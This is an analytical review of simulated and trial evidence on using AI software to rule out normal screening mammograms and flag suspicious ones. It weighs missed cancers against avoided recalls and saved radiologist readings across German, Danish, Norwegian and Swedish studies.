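When rule-out is simulated on archived mammograms, it can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so neither measure alone is enough to judge whether screening has improved. Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed putting both effects on one scale in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023; final version in *Medical Decision Making*, 2025).

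They assign a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to each of the four possible results: a true positive (TP), a false negative (FN), a true negative (TN) and a false positive (FP). Only one ratio of these matters for the comparison, the relative utility:

*R* = (*U*<sub>TP</sub> − *U*<sub>FN</sub>) / (*U*<sub>TN</sub> − *U*<sub>FP</sub>)

*R* is the benefit of recalling a woman with cancer instead of missing her, divided by the benefit of leaving a healthy woman alone instead of recalling her. If rule-out misses *e* more cancers and avoids *a* needless recalls, the net benefit is *a* − *R e*, measured in needless recalls avoided. Rule-out therefore improves screening when it avoids more than *R* needless recalls for each additional cancer it misses.

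Fan and colleagues infer *R* from what radiologists do. A radiologist who recalled a few more women would find a few more cancers and raise more false alarms. If she already strikes the best balance, the number of extra false alarms she would accept for each extra cancer found shows how much weight she gives to each. Abbey and colleagues had earlier used this reasoning to estimate *R* at 162 from data on a large American trial. Fan and colleagues applied it to published recall and detection rates for European double reading and got 111. American radiologists recall more women, which is consistent with a higher value.

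Fan and colleagues tested the method on the 2019 American simulation by Yala and colleagues, which had 26,540 exams. Letting AI rule out 19% of them lowered sensitivity from 90.6% to 90.1% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%. That is about one more missed cancer and about 185 fewer recalls, just above the break-even figure of 162 recalls. Because the result depends on a single cancer, it is weak evidence, and Fan and colleagues put the probability of a real gain at 72%.

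For other cut-offs they report an index, which is sensitivity minus a weighted false positive rate:

*c* = sensitivity − [(1 − *π*) / (*π R*)] × (1 − specificity)

Here *π* is the share of women who have cancer. A programme that recalled nobody would score zero. The index was 0.850 when radiologists read every exam, 0.835 when the AI closed 30% of exams and 0.793 when it closed 50%. Closing half the exams would therefore lose about 7% of the benefit of screening, as measured by this index. In a Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues, a similar index fell by 3% when the AI closed half of the exams and by 11% when it closed 70%. Fan and colleagues found no significant improvement at any cut-off, but they note that the reduction in reading might make up for the small losses.

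Mirai passes the same test only at a cut-off of 0.02, the lowest with any closed exams in the published results. At that cut-off, it closes 10% of exams, avoids 593 recalls and loses two cancers. At a cut-off of 0.05, it avoids 81 needless recalls for each cancer lost, half of what an *R* of 162 requires. For the same software and the same women, the recommended share of exams to close is 75% under Youden's J, 36% under the adjusted rate with *f* at 30%, and 10% under expected utility.

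Bernstein and colleagues object that any value of *R* is hard to justify, economically or ethically. Their objection is fair, because an *R* of 162 is too high if American radiologists recall too many women, and a single value ignores differences between women at high and low risk. Their other criticism, that the method overlooks cancers radiologists would have missed anyway, seems mistaken. Fan and colleagues compare two ways of reading the same exams, so cancers missed in both don't affect the difference.

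More importantly, expected utility gives no value to the radiologist's time, and saving that time is the main reason for closing exams automatically. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much a saved reading must be worth to justify each step. Raising Mirai's cut-off to 0.05 loses 30 cancers, which count as 4,860 needless recalls at *R* = 162. It avoids 2,444 recalls, leaving a shortfall of 2,416, and saves 41,127 readings. The step therefore breaks even if saving one reading is worth about a seventeenth as much as avoiding one needless recall. The break-even value rises to a quarter for the step from 0.05 to 0.10 and to about two fifths from 0.10 to 0.20. Above 0.20, a saved reading would have to be worth more than an avoided recall.

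Shafie and colleagues cite Canadian costs that help to judge these fractions. A radiologist in Ontario receives about CAD$31 for reading a screening mammogram. In a Canadian model of screening every two years, 1,000 women followed from the age of 40 had 1,484 recalls and CAD$127,500 in related diagnostic costs, or about CAD$86 per recall. In money alone, a reading costs about a third as much as a needless recall, and the ratio is lower if the woman's worry is also counted. By this estimate, closing exams up to 0.05 could well be worthwhile, the step to 0.10 is doubtful, and going further is not worthwhile. Because the prices are Canadian and the mammograms are Californian, only the rough size of the answer is reliable.

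*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (2025) gives a fuller costing of three options: radiologists reading every exam, AI reading every exam, and delegation, in which the AI refers ambiguous or high-risk exams to radiologists. According to the University of Illinois, the costs include implementation, radiologist time, follow-up and possible litigation. On data from an AI contest, delegation cost 17.5% to 30.1% less than radiologists working alone. Such a calculation still requires a price for a missed cancer, and that price largely determines the cut-off.

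### Why it matters where the AI and the radiologist agree

Two AI systems with the same accuracy can do different amounts of harm when they close exams without a radiologist reading them. Suppose a radiologist would recall 80 of 100 women with cancer, and an AI system closes the exams of 10 of the 100. If its errors are unrelated to hers, she would have recalled eight of those ten, and sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. If all ten are among the 20 women she would have missed, sensitivity stays at 80%.

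For healthy women, by contrast, it is better if the AI's false alarms differ from the radiologist's. Suppose the radiologist would needlessly recall 80 of 1,000 healthy women and the AI closes half of the 1,000 exams. If their errors are unrelated, 40 needless recalls are avoided. If the AI flags the same 80 women, it refers them all to her and none are avoided. A good rule-out program therefore refers the cancers that radiologists would detect and closes the exams of healthy women they would needlessly recall.

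For simple yes-or-no decisions, the combined sensitivity is

*s*<sub>A</sub> *s*<sub>R</sub> + *φ* √[*s*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>A</sub>) *s*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>R</sub>)]

where *s*<sub>A</sub> is the share of cancers the AI refers, *s*<sub>R</sub> is the radiologist's own sensitivity and *φ* is the correlation between their decisions on women with cancer. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 gives 78%, so two of the ten closed cancers are real losses.

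The San Francisco figures show both effects. If Mirai's errors had been unrelated to the radiologists', the software at the 0.20 cut-off would have lost 185 of the 223 cancers among the closed exams and avoided about 6,900 needless recalls. It actually lost 141 cancers, because Mirai and the radiologists tended to miss the same ones, and avoided 5,803 needless recalls.

Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, worked this out for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a reader's sensitivity against her false positive rate as she lowers her threshold for recall. Once an AI system has closed some exams, the curve stops short, because the radiologist cannot recall those women. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled the AI's and the radiologist's scores with copulas, functions that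 join two distributions into one with a chosen correlation. For several common types of copula, they proved that the area under the combined curve grows as the scores become more correlated on cancers and shrinks as they become more correlated on healthy women.

They checked the theory on three collections of mammograms:

| Collection | Area under the curve, AI | Area under the curve, radiologist | Correlation on cancers | Correlation on healthy cases |
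|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory University, Atlanta | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Karolinska, Stockholm | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Radboud, Netherlands | Higher than the radiologist's | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

In the Atlanta test, the AI ruled out half of the healthy images, and the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 76% to 70% while their specificity rose from 77% to 88%. In the Stockholm test, a commercial program also ruled out half of the healthy exams, but sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in any breast-density group, and specificity rose by four to seven points. With Mirai, sensitivity fell by 6.5 points when it ruled out half of the San Francisco exams. The Stockholm program was more accurate than the Atlanta one, and its scores matched the radiologist's judgments about which women had cancer far more closely.

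The Stockholm comparison was with a single radiologist, whose sensitivity was only 66% counting cancers found within two years. A second reader would have caught some of the cancers the first missed, so the loss compared with double reading could be larger. The Atlanta and Stockholm data contain only the radiologists' actual decisions, so Mastrianni and colleagues had to assume that the rest of each radiologist's curve had the same shape as the AI's. The Dutch data avoid this problem because radiologists rated each mammogram from 0 to 100, but they cover only 150 women, half of whom had cancer. In those data, Transpara 2.1.0 combined with a middle-ranking radiologist did better than the radiologist alone but worse than Transpara alone.

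When the AI recalls women by itself, the effects of its correlation with the radiologist reverse. An upper cut-off is most useful if the software flags cancers that the radiologist misses, and does the least harm if its false alarms are ones she would have raised anyway. Decision referral applies both cut-offs to the same score, so the agreement that makes it safe to close exams also limits how many extra cancers the AI can find. Getting both benefits would require software that misses the same cancers as radiologists at low scores but finds cancers they miss at high scores.

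The simulated losses in all three collections rest on the assumption that radiologists keep the same recall standard after the AI has closed some exams. Mastrianni and colleagues call that unlikely, since people change their standard when cancer becomes more common among the exams they read. Fan and colleagues point out that if radiologists adjusted optimally, the combination of AI and radiologists would perform at least as well as in the simulation. But radiologists might adjust badly, and the combination could then perform worse.

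### Training the network for the cut-off

Shafie and colleagues recalculate the cut-off while the network is still training, in a method they call TRUST. At the start of each pass through the training images, the software scores a separate tenth of the exams. It looks for the highest cut-off *τ* at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of the images below it show cancer. During the pass, every cancer image with a score *p* then adds a penalty of

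max(0, *τ* + 0.10 − *p*)

A cancer that scores well above the cut-off adds no penalty, and the penalty grows the further a cancer's score falls below the margin. The network's scores shift as it learns, so the software recalculates *τ* before the next pass.

Shafie and colleagues compared this with a version that used the same penalty but kept *τ* at 0.05 throughout. With a target of referring at least 98% of cancers, recalculating *τ* raised the share of closed exams from 15.5% to 19.7% in the Canadian data and from 9.9% to 14.3% in a larger American and Australian set. In the larger set, the improved network closed the most exams of the five versions tested, despite having the lowest AUC. The AUC measures ranking across all scores, whereas rule-out depends on whether any cancers receive the very lowest scores.

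Shafie and colleagues call the result certified dismissal, based on their upper limit of 0.70% for cancer among the closed Canadian exams. The calculation assumes that each observation is independent. They therefore counted exams instead of images, since four images of the same woman are not independent. The limit applies to future patients only if those patients and their mammograms resemble the ones in the test.

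Meeting the 0.70% limit is an achievement in the Canadian test set, where 2.5% of exams had cancer, but a program that closed exams at random would meet it in a population where 0.6% of women have cancer. The limit also covers all cancers among the closed exams, including those a radiologist would have missed, so it does not directly measure how many diagnoses women would lose.

The Canadian figure pools the scores of five networks, each trained on a different part of the data, so it is not the result of any single program that a clinic could install. A single network trained on the American and Australian exams closed 13% of the Canadian ones, with a limit of 1.06%. Shafie and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of future clinical safety.

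### How many exams does it take to show that misses are rare?

Suppose a programme checks *n* closed exams and finds no cancers. If the true rate of cancer among closed exams is *r*, the probability of finding none is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *r* for which this probability is at least 5% is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works well for *n* above 30.

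A thousand closed exams without a cancer are compatible with a true cancer rate of 0.3%, or 30 per 10,000, which is half the rate in an ordinary screening population. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a programme needs 30,000 closed exams without a cancer, and more if it finds any.

| Cancers found among closed exams | Exams needed to show a rate below 7 per 10,000 | Exams needed to show a rate below 1 per 10,000 |
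|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 6,800 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 11,100 | 78,000 |

Mirai's net rate of lost cancers at the 0.05 cut-off is 7 per 10,000 closed exams, but this figure is uncertain. With 30 cancers lost in 41,127 closed exams, the true rate could be as high as 10 per 10,000. Software of this quality is also unlikely to achieve a perfect record, since even the safest tenth of the San Francisco exams included three cancers, two of which radiologists had recalled.

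An archive can supply these numbers with fairly little effort because radiologists have already read every exam. In a live programme that closes half of its exams, 60,000 women would have to attend to provide 30,000 closed exams. The programme would then have to wait for missed cancers to surface, because no radiologist would have read the closed exams. If the company updated its software during that time, the count would have to start again.

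## What did the German decision-referral simulation show?

Simulating decision referral requires exams that radiologists have already read. Leibig and colleagues used 1,193,197 such exams from 453,104 women, taken at eight sites of the German national programme between 2007 and 2020. They asked whether software could improve a radiologist's accuracy and reduce her workload by deciding only the exams with very low or very high scores.

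Four of the six authors had positions at Vara, which funded the study and helped collect and analyse the data and prepare the manuscript. The authors from outside the company controlled the data and made the decision to publish. The team released its evaluation code and the data behind its results, but not the network. The paper appeared in July 2022, so the software it describes is now more than four years old.

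### From archive to test set

Six of the sites supplied the exams for developing the network and for an internal test set of 1,670 screen-detected cancers and 19,997 normal exams. The other two sites supplied an external test set of 2,793 screen-detected cancers and 80,058 normal exams. The external results matter more because the network was developed without images from those two sites.

An exam counted as normal only if the woman had another clear exam at least two years later. Women with interval cancers therefore appear in neither group. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may also exclude women who stopped attending or who had reached their last invitation at 69.

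Cancers make up 3.4% of the external set, compared with about 0.6% in German screening, because the team deliberately collected more of the suspicious exams. They corrected for this with weights. For example, if 10,000 healthy women attend screening and radiologists send 1,000 of them to consensus, software that flags 300 of those 1,000 and 450 of the other 9,000 has a specificity of 92.5%. If an archive contains all 1,000 consensus exams but only 900 of the others, the software flags 345 of these 1,900 exams, and its specificity appears to be 82%. Counting each of the 900 exams ten times brings the figure back to 92.5%.

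The comparison uses each radiologist's own decision before the consensus meeting, averaged over the two readers. A false positive in this study is therefore a healthy woman whose exam one radiologist flags for discussion. Most of these women are never recalled, so higher specificity mainly means fewer needless discussions, with a smaller reduction in needless recalls.

### The main result

Leibig and colleagues tried 16 pairs of cut-offs and based their main results on the pair labelled NT@0.97+SN@0.98. NT stands for normal triaging and SN for safety net. The numbers are validation results, with 97% of cancers scoring above the lower cut-off and 98% of normal exams scoring below the upper one. The developers therefore accepted in advance that 3% of cancers would be tagged as normal and 2% of healthy women would be flagged as suspicious.

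The external test gave these results:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams triaged as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Standalone AI | 84.6% | 91.3% | All decided by AI |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |

The software alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the average radiologist, but the software and radiologist combined had higher. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. On the internal test set, decision referral raised sensitivity by 4.0 percentage points and specificity by 0.5, with 60.7% of exams triaged. Sensitivity also rose at the new sites, but by less.

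The combination did better because the software outperformed the radiologists' recorded decisions on the exams it kept. Its AUC on those exams was 0.982, compared with 0.951 on all external exams.

Sensitivity rose more for in situ cancers (4.9 points) than for invasive ones (2.5 points), and more for calcifications than for masses. It did not fall significantly in any subgroup. These are net figures, so a subgroup can show a gain even if the software tagged some of its cancers as normal.

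### What more autonomy costs

The 16 configurations show how performance changes as the software takes over more exams. Each cell gives the change in sensitivity, then specificity, in percentage points compared with one radiologist on the external test set.

| Lower cut-off | Exams triaged | SN@0.99 | SN@0.98 | SN@0.97 | SN@0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT@0.99 | 44.5% | +2.4 / +0.6 | +3.8 / −0.1 | +4.6 / −0.8 | +6.1 / −2.4 |
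| NT@0.98 | 53.1% | +2.1 / +1.0 | +3.5 / +0.3 | +4.2 / −0.3 | +5.8 / −1.9 |
| NT@0.97 | 63.0% | +1.2 / +1.7 | +2.6 / +1.0 | +3.4 / +0.3 | +4.9 / −1.3 |
| NT@0.95 | 73.8% | −0.4 / +2.5 | +1.0 / +1.8 | +1.8 / +1.2 | +3.3 / −0.4 |

In every column, sensitivity falls as the software triages more exams, and the drop gets larger at each step. Sensitivity falls 0.3 points when the share of exams triaged rises from 44.5% to 53.1%, another 0.9 points at 63.0%, and about 1.6 more at 73.8%. With the strictest safety net (SN@0.99), that last step takes sensitivity from above the radiologist's to 0.4 points below it, a difference small enough to be chance.

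Across a row, loosening the safety net restores sensitivity. At NT@0.95+SN@0.97, the software still triages 73.8% of exams, and the combination still beats one radiologist on both measures. A developer can therefore offset cancers missed in low-scoring exams with extra cancers found in high-scoring ones. The total improves, but the women whose cancers the software tagged as normal do not benefit.

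AuntMinnie's 2022 news report *Radiologists and AI* stated that the approach could safely reduce work by as much as 70%. A reduction that large requires the NT@0.95 setting, which by design tags about one in twenty screen-detected cancers as normal. The reduction also applies to only one of the two radiologists.

### One radiologist or two?

In the simulated design, decision referral replaces one reader in a double-reading programme. The other radiologist still reads every exam, so the AI never decides an exam alone. The 63% is therefore a share of one radiologist's readings, or just under a third of all readings.

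All the cancers in the test set were screen-detected, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. Out of every 1,000 such cancers, a single radiologist finds 872 and decision referral finds 898. The single radiologist misses 128 cancers that a second radiologist would find, and the software recovers 26 of them.

The same construction gives an estimate of where the 26 come from. Suppose the software also tagged 3% of cancers as normal at the new sites, or 30 in 1,000. At least one of the two original readers had flagged each of these, so the average reader had flagged 15 to 30 of them. Normal triaging would therefore lose 15 to 30 cancers, and the safety net would have to find 41 to 56 that the radiologist missed for a net gain of 26.

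Vara's *Decision Referral*, the company's explanation of the method, claims that one of the two radiologists misses 69% of the cancers that the other finds. But its figure for the average radiologist's sensitivity, 84.4%, implies that both radiologists find about 69% of the cancers and only one finds the other 31%, if each misses 15.6% and the other always catches them. The correct figure is therefore 31%, which still means that the second reader matters for almost a third of the cancers.

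Leibig and colleagues suggest that both radiologists could use decision referral, which would save more than half of all readings. No radiologist would then read an exam tagged as normal. In their test set, about 30 of every 1,000 cancers would go unread, and the safety net could not offset this loss because the set contains no cancers that both radiologists had missed. Sensitivity would be about 97% of the level achieved by double reading. In a programme that finds 60 cancers among 10,000 women, roughly two of the 60 would be missed. They leave this design to future research, which they say should include interval cancers.

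### What if radiologists disagree with the software?

The simulation assumes that the radiologist accepts every warning and signs every normal report the software has prepared, even when the woman has cancer.

Radiologists would improve on the simulated results by correcting some of the software's errors, but they could also worsen them by rejecting correct warnings. Leibig and colleagues' argument that the real results can only be better holds only for the first case. In the live German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists accepted fewer than half of all warnings. Many of the rejected ones were probably false alarms, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many cancers radiologists missed by rejecting warnings. But if radiologists rejected half of the correct warnings in the simulation, the safety net would find 20 to 28 extra cancers per 1,000 instead of 41 to 56. Normal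 triaging would still lose 15 to 30, so the net result would be between two fewer cancers and five or six more.

For normal triaging, Leibig and colleagues intended radiologists to keep the final decision, with the software's normal results appearing as prefilled reports. If the radiologist examines the images before signing, she may catch some of the cancers the software tagged as normal, but she has then done most of the reading it was supposed to save. If she signs without looking, she saves that work but provides no real oversight. The simulation counts the full saving, so it describes the case in which she signs without looking.

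The autonomous version of Vara's software, certified in 2026, closes some exams without a radiologist reading them, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The 2022 simulation did not test this arrangement, because a second radiologist read every exam.

### Adding the cancers that both radiologists missed

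At the 2022 European Congress of Radiology, several of the same researchers presented a simulation that included interval cancers. *Can an AI-based decision referral approach improve the overall sensitivity* (Bunk, Byng and colleagues, 2022) used 24,501 exams from eight German screening units: 2,105 with screen-detected cancers, 2,396 from women who later had interval cancers, and 20,000 normal exams. The researchers chose more cautious cut-offs, NT@0.98 and SN@0.99, and measured the sensitivity of the whole programme instead of one reader's.

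Double reading found 59.7% of the cancers in this simulation. Decision referral raised that by 3.9 points (range 2.8 to 5.2) and triaged 50.7% of exams for each radiologist. No method could beat double reading in the earlier test set, because it left out cancers that both radiologists missed. This simulation counted those cancers, so an improvement was possible, and decision referral appeared to achieve one.

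Out of 1,000 cancers, double reading would find 597 and miss 403. The software would find a net 39 more. If it also tagged 2% of the 597 as normal, it would lose about 12, so it would have to flag about 51 of the 403 missed cancers, or 13%. According to the conference abstract, the software detected 20.5% of missed cancers. That would be about 83 of the 403, too many for a net gain of 39, and it is unclear from the abstract which missed cancers the percentage covers.

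It is also generous to count a high score as a detection whenever the woman later develops cancer, because the software may have marked a harmless spot or even the other breast. Byng and colleagues (2022), in *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program*, applied a stricter test to what is very probably the same group of 2,396 women. Reviewers looking back at the exams judged that radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer in 374 of the women and that another 468 had only minimal signs. At 99% specificity, the software flagged and correctly located 103 of the overlooked cancers and 57 of those with minimal signs, together 7% of all the interval cancers. If only that 7% counted, the programme's gain would shrink from 3.9 points to about 1.5.

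The low starting sensitivity also favours the software. The safety net has more cancers to find in a programme that misses 40% of them than in one that misses a quarter, the share that double reading missed in the Swedish MASAI trial.

### A test by researchers outside the company

A Norwegian study with no authors from Vara provides a check on these figures. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran version 2.8 of the software on exams from 2004 to 2021. The data included 5,977 screen-detected and 1,812 interval cancers, so double reading had a sensitivity of 76.7%.

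Ruling out the 70% of exams with the lowest scores would have missed 107 screen-detected cancers, or 1.8%, and lowered sensitivity to 75.3%. Ruling out half would have missed 21. This is better than the German result of 2022, in which triaging 63% of exams meant missing 3%. Part of the difference may come from the method. Hovda and colleagues set their cut-offs as percentages of the same exams they analysed, whereas Leibig and colleagues applied theirs to new sites, where scores can shift.

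Hovda and colleagues report the safety net separately, but their counts allow a rough combination of the two.

| Exams closed | Exams flagged as suspicious | Screen-detected cancers lost | Interval cancers flagged | Highest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (double reading) | None | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Lowest 50% | Top 1% | 21 | 147 | 78.4% |
| Lowest 50% | Top 2% | 21 | 265 | 79.9% |
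| Lowest 70% | Top 1% | 107 | 147 | 77.2% |
| Lowest 70% | Top 2% | 107 | 265 | 78.8% |

The German setting, which flagged 1% of healthy women, corresponds to flagging somewhere between the top 1% and 2% of all Norwegian exams. If half of the exams were ruled out, the Norwegian gain would therefore be at most 1.6 to 3.1 points, somewhat below the German gain of 3.9.

These are upper limits because they count every flagged interval cancer as found. Of the 147 women in the top 1%, 51 had already gone to consensus because a radiologist had flagged them, and 21 of those had been recalled, examined and cleared. A warning from the software would have sent these 51 women to consensus again, although consensus had not led to a diagnosis the first time. If only the other 96 count, closing half of the exams still raises sensitivity by about one point, but closing 70% leaves it almost unchanged. Hovda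 and colleagues also did not check whether the software had marked the right place.

### The larger study of 2024

Vara also funded a bigger simulation. In *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes* (2024), Fisches and colleagues tested version 2.10 on about 1.66 million German, 224,000 British and 23,000 Swedish exams. They compared seven ways of using the software and measured each against the whole programme.

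In the German data, double reading found 6.32 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 41 women per 1,000. Decision referral at programme level found 6.85 and recalled about 36, with 84% less reading. Decision referral could exceed the programme's own detection rate only if the simulation credited the software with cancers that the programme had missed, so the questions about location and about what a recall would have revealed apply here too. In the British data, decision referral also found more cancers, 8.59 per 1,000 against 8.19 without it, but this result is less certain because its confidence interval (8.12 to 9.06) includes the programme's own rate.

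Normal triaging was the only one of the seven strategies that showed no potential to improve screening results. This fits the calculation from the 2022 data, in which all the extra cancers came from the safety net. A programme that adopted only normal triaging would save reading time, but these simulations give no reason to expect it to detect more cancers.

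## What did the Danish and Swedish archive simulations show?

Researchers in Denmark and Sweden compared the software with the whole double-reading programme, a harder comparison than the 2022 German simulation, which compared decision referral with a single radiologist. Most of their archives also contain exams from consecutive women in ordinary screening, so the raw counts show directly how many exams the software would rule out as normal and how many cancers it would miss.

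### Copenhagen: low scores closed, top scores recalled

Lauritzen and colleagues (2022), in *An artificial intelligence-based mammography screening protocol*, simulated decision referral on the exams of 114,421 women screened in the Danish Capital Region in 2014 and 2015. Over two years of follow-up, the archive recorded 791 screen-detected cancers, 327 interval cancers and 2,107 false positives. Transpara 1.7.0 scored each exam from 0 to 10. The software cleared exams scoring below 5 as normal and recalled women scoring above 9.989, while two radiologists read everything in between. The researchers had chosen the upper cut-off using a separate group of women from the same programme, aiming to match the radiologists' sensitivity.

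Vejborg (2026), who heads the screening programme, reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* that a founder of the software collaborated on the project. The project was therefore not fully independent of the developers. Vejborg adds that the software was not trained on any of the region's mammograms.

| | Double reading | Simulated decision referral |
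|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 1,118 | 791 (70.8%) | 779 (69.7%) |
| False positives | 2,107 | 1,578 |
| Specificity | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Women recalled | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Exams that radiologists read | 114,421 | 42,836 |

Radiologists would have read 62.6% fewer exams and raised 25.1% fewer false alarms. For every 10,000 women, that means one fewer cancer detected, 46 fewer needless recalls and about 12,500 fewer readings out of 20,000. Results were similar across breast density categories, although the sensitivity results within the categories were not statistically significant.

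As in the German simulations, the difference of 12 cancers is the number lost among the closed exams minus the number gained from direct recall. The software would therefore have missed at least 12 screen-detected cancers, and possibly many more. If it missed 20, for example, it must also have recalled eight women who later had an interval cancer.

The 62.6% is slightly too high to compare directly with plain rule-out, because it includes exams that the software recalled without a radiologist reading them. The simulation produced 2,357 recalls in total. Even if the software had made all of them alone, it would still have closed 69,228 exams (60.5%) as normal.

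Lauritzen and colleagues counted interval cancers as misses, so double reading had a sensitivity of only 70.8%. If they had counted only screen-detected cancers, double reading would have scored 100% and the simulated protocol at most 98.5%. The choice also affects their conclusion that the protocol's sensitivity was non-inferior, meaning that any true loss was probably smaller than a preset margin. A loss of 12 cancers is 1.5% of the 791 that radiologists found, but 1.1% of all 1,118. Including many cancers that neither method found therefore makes the same loss more likely to fall within a margin expressed in percentage points.

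Another 1,473 women had what the researchers call long-term cancers. They are among the 113,303 women counted as healthy in the specificity calculation, so if the software had recalled one of them, that recall would have counted as a false alarm.

### Was the Copenhagen exchange worthwhile?

The simulated protocol avoided 529 needless recalls but lost 12 cancers, or about 44 recalls avoided for each cancer lost. Fan and colleagues had estimated that one cancer is implicitly worth 111 needless recalls in European double reading. At that rate, the 12 lost cancers equal 1,332 needless recalls, 803 more than the protocol avoided, so on accuracy alone it would make screening slightly worse.

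That leaves out about 143,000 saved readings, which make up for the shortfall if saving one reading is worth at least 1/180 of avoiding a needless recall. Vejborg estimates that one diagnostic work-up, with a clinical examination, ultrasound and sometimes a needle biopsy, takes as much effort as 30 to 50 single readings. By that estimate, a reading is worth 1/50 to 1/30 of a recall in clinic time, well above the break-even value. Even at 1/50, the protocol would be worthwhile until the net loss reached about 30 cancers. This rough calculation leaves out a woman's worry after a recall and uses an exchange rate inferred from other programmes, but the margin is fairly wide.

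Much of the protocol's specificity comes from the radiologists who read the exams with middle scores. Vejborg reports that a preliminary run, in which the software decided every exam and was set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, produced 5,825 false positives instead of 2,107.

The Capital Region introduced the software in November 2021 but did not adopt the simulated protocol. A radiologist still reads every low-score exam, and the software cannot recall a woman by itself.

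### Southern Denmark: a different use of the same software

Two studies from the Region of Southern Denmark, often mentioned alongside the Copenhagen simulation, tested AI as a reader and did not let it clear exams on its own. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) compared AI with radiologists at two cut-offs, one matching the first reader's average sensitivity and the other matching the first reader's average specificity. Elhakim and colleagues then simulated replacing one of the two radiologists with Transpara 1.7.0 on 257,671 exams.

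Sossavi and colleagues report that, with the cut-off at 9.57, the programme would have found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.74 and recalled 3.36% of women instead of 2.70%. Raising the cut-off to 9.71 brought recalls back to 2.71% but lowered detection to 5.13 per 1,000. An increase of 0.14 on a ten-point scale therefore meant about 100 fewer cancers detected in this population. Small changes could have similar effects in any design that, like Copenhagen's, places its recall cut-off near the top of the scale.

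### Malmö: half of the exams, a tenth of the cancers

Lång and colleagues tested rule-out alone with an older version of the same software, Transpara 1.4.0, on mammograms taken from 2012 to 2015 of 9,581 women aged 40 to 74 in a Malmö screening trial. The developers had calibrated the software's scores from 1 to 10 so that each would cover roughly a tenth of screening exams.

| AI score | Exams | Screen-detected cancers | False positives |
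|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,004 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 825 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 894 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,271 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,088 | 3 | 17 |
| 6 to 10 | 4,499 | 61 | 135 |

Ruling out exams with scores of 1 and 2 would have removed 19.1% of the caseload without missing any of the 68 cancers. Ruling out scores up to 5 would have removed 53.0% of the caseload and avoided 52 false positives, but missed seven cancers. All seven were invasive, and a panel of three radiologists judged six clearly visible. Lång and colleagues considered this many missed cancers unacceptable, though they noted that three of the seven were small tumours with an excellent prognosis.

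The arithmetic used for Copenhagen supports their caution about closing half of the exams. The seven cancers missed count as 777 needless recalls, while the benefits are 52 needless recalls avoided and about 10,000 readings saved, which count as another 200 to 340 recalls. Closing only exams with scores of 1 and 2 easily passes the same test because it misses no known cancer.

The simulation missed none of the 68 known cancers, but that is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion missed extends to 5.3%, so the result does not rule out missing one cancer in twenty.

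These figures do not count interval cancers as misses, because the group was too small to analyse them. Lång and colleagues report that no woman with a score of 1 or 2 was later diagnosed with one. They expected legal and ethical difficulties if software alone missed a cancer, and suggested using the score to decide whether a mammogram needs one reader or two, as MASAI later did.

### Stockholm: more cancers, a selected group

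Karin Dembrower and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute tested software from another company, Korea's Lunit. Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a sample of 7,364 women aged 40 to 74 with mammograms from 2009 to 2015. The researchers had added cancer cases to the sample, so 547 of the women (about 7%) had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

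The cut-off was a share of exams rather than a fixed score. Closing the lowest-scoring 60% of exams would have missed none of the 347 screen-detected cancers. Closing 70% would have missed one (0.3%), and closing 80% would have missed nine (2.6%). Interval cancers did not count as misses in this part of the study.

In Stockholm, closing 60% of exams missed none of 347 cancers, while in Malmö, closing 53% missed seven of 68. That gap is far too large to be chance. The software is the most obvious difference, but the mammography machines (Hologic in Stockholm, Siemens in Malmö) and the selection of women also differed. The Stockholm researchers also set their cut-offs on the same exams they analysed, which gave those cut-offs the same advantage as the Norwegian ones.

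Dembrower and colleagues proposed extra imaging with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for high-scoring women whom radiologists had cleared. To estimate the benefit, they looked at earlier mammograms of women who were diagnosed later.

| Women offered MRI | Later interval cancers among them | Cancers found at the next round among them |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of scores | 24 of 200 (12%) | 48 of 347 (14%) |
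| Top 5% of scores | 53 of 200 (27%) | 121 of 347 (35%) |

The invented cohort of 10,000 women has 18 interval cancers and perhaps 48 cancers found at the next round. Scanning the top 1% with MRI would take about 100 scans and find up to nine of these cancers. Scanning the top 5% would take 500 scans and find up to 22. The extra 400 scans would find about three cancers per 100, compared with up to nine in the first 100.

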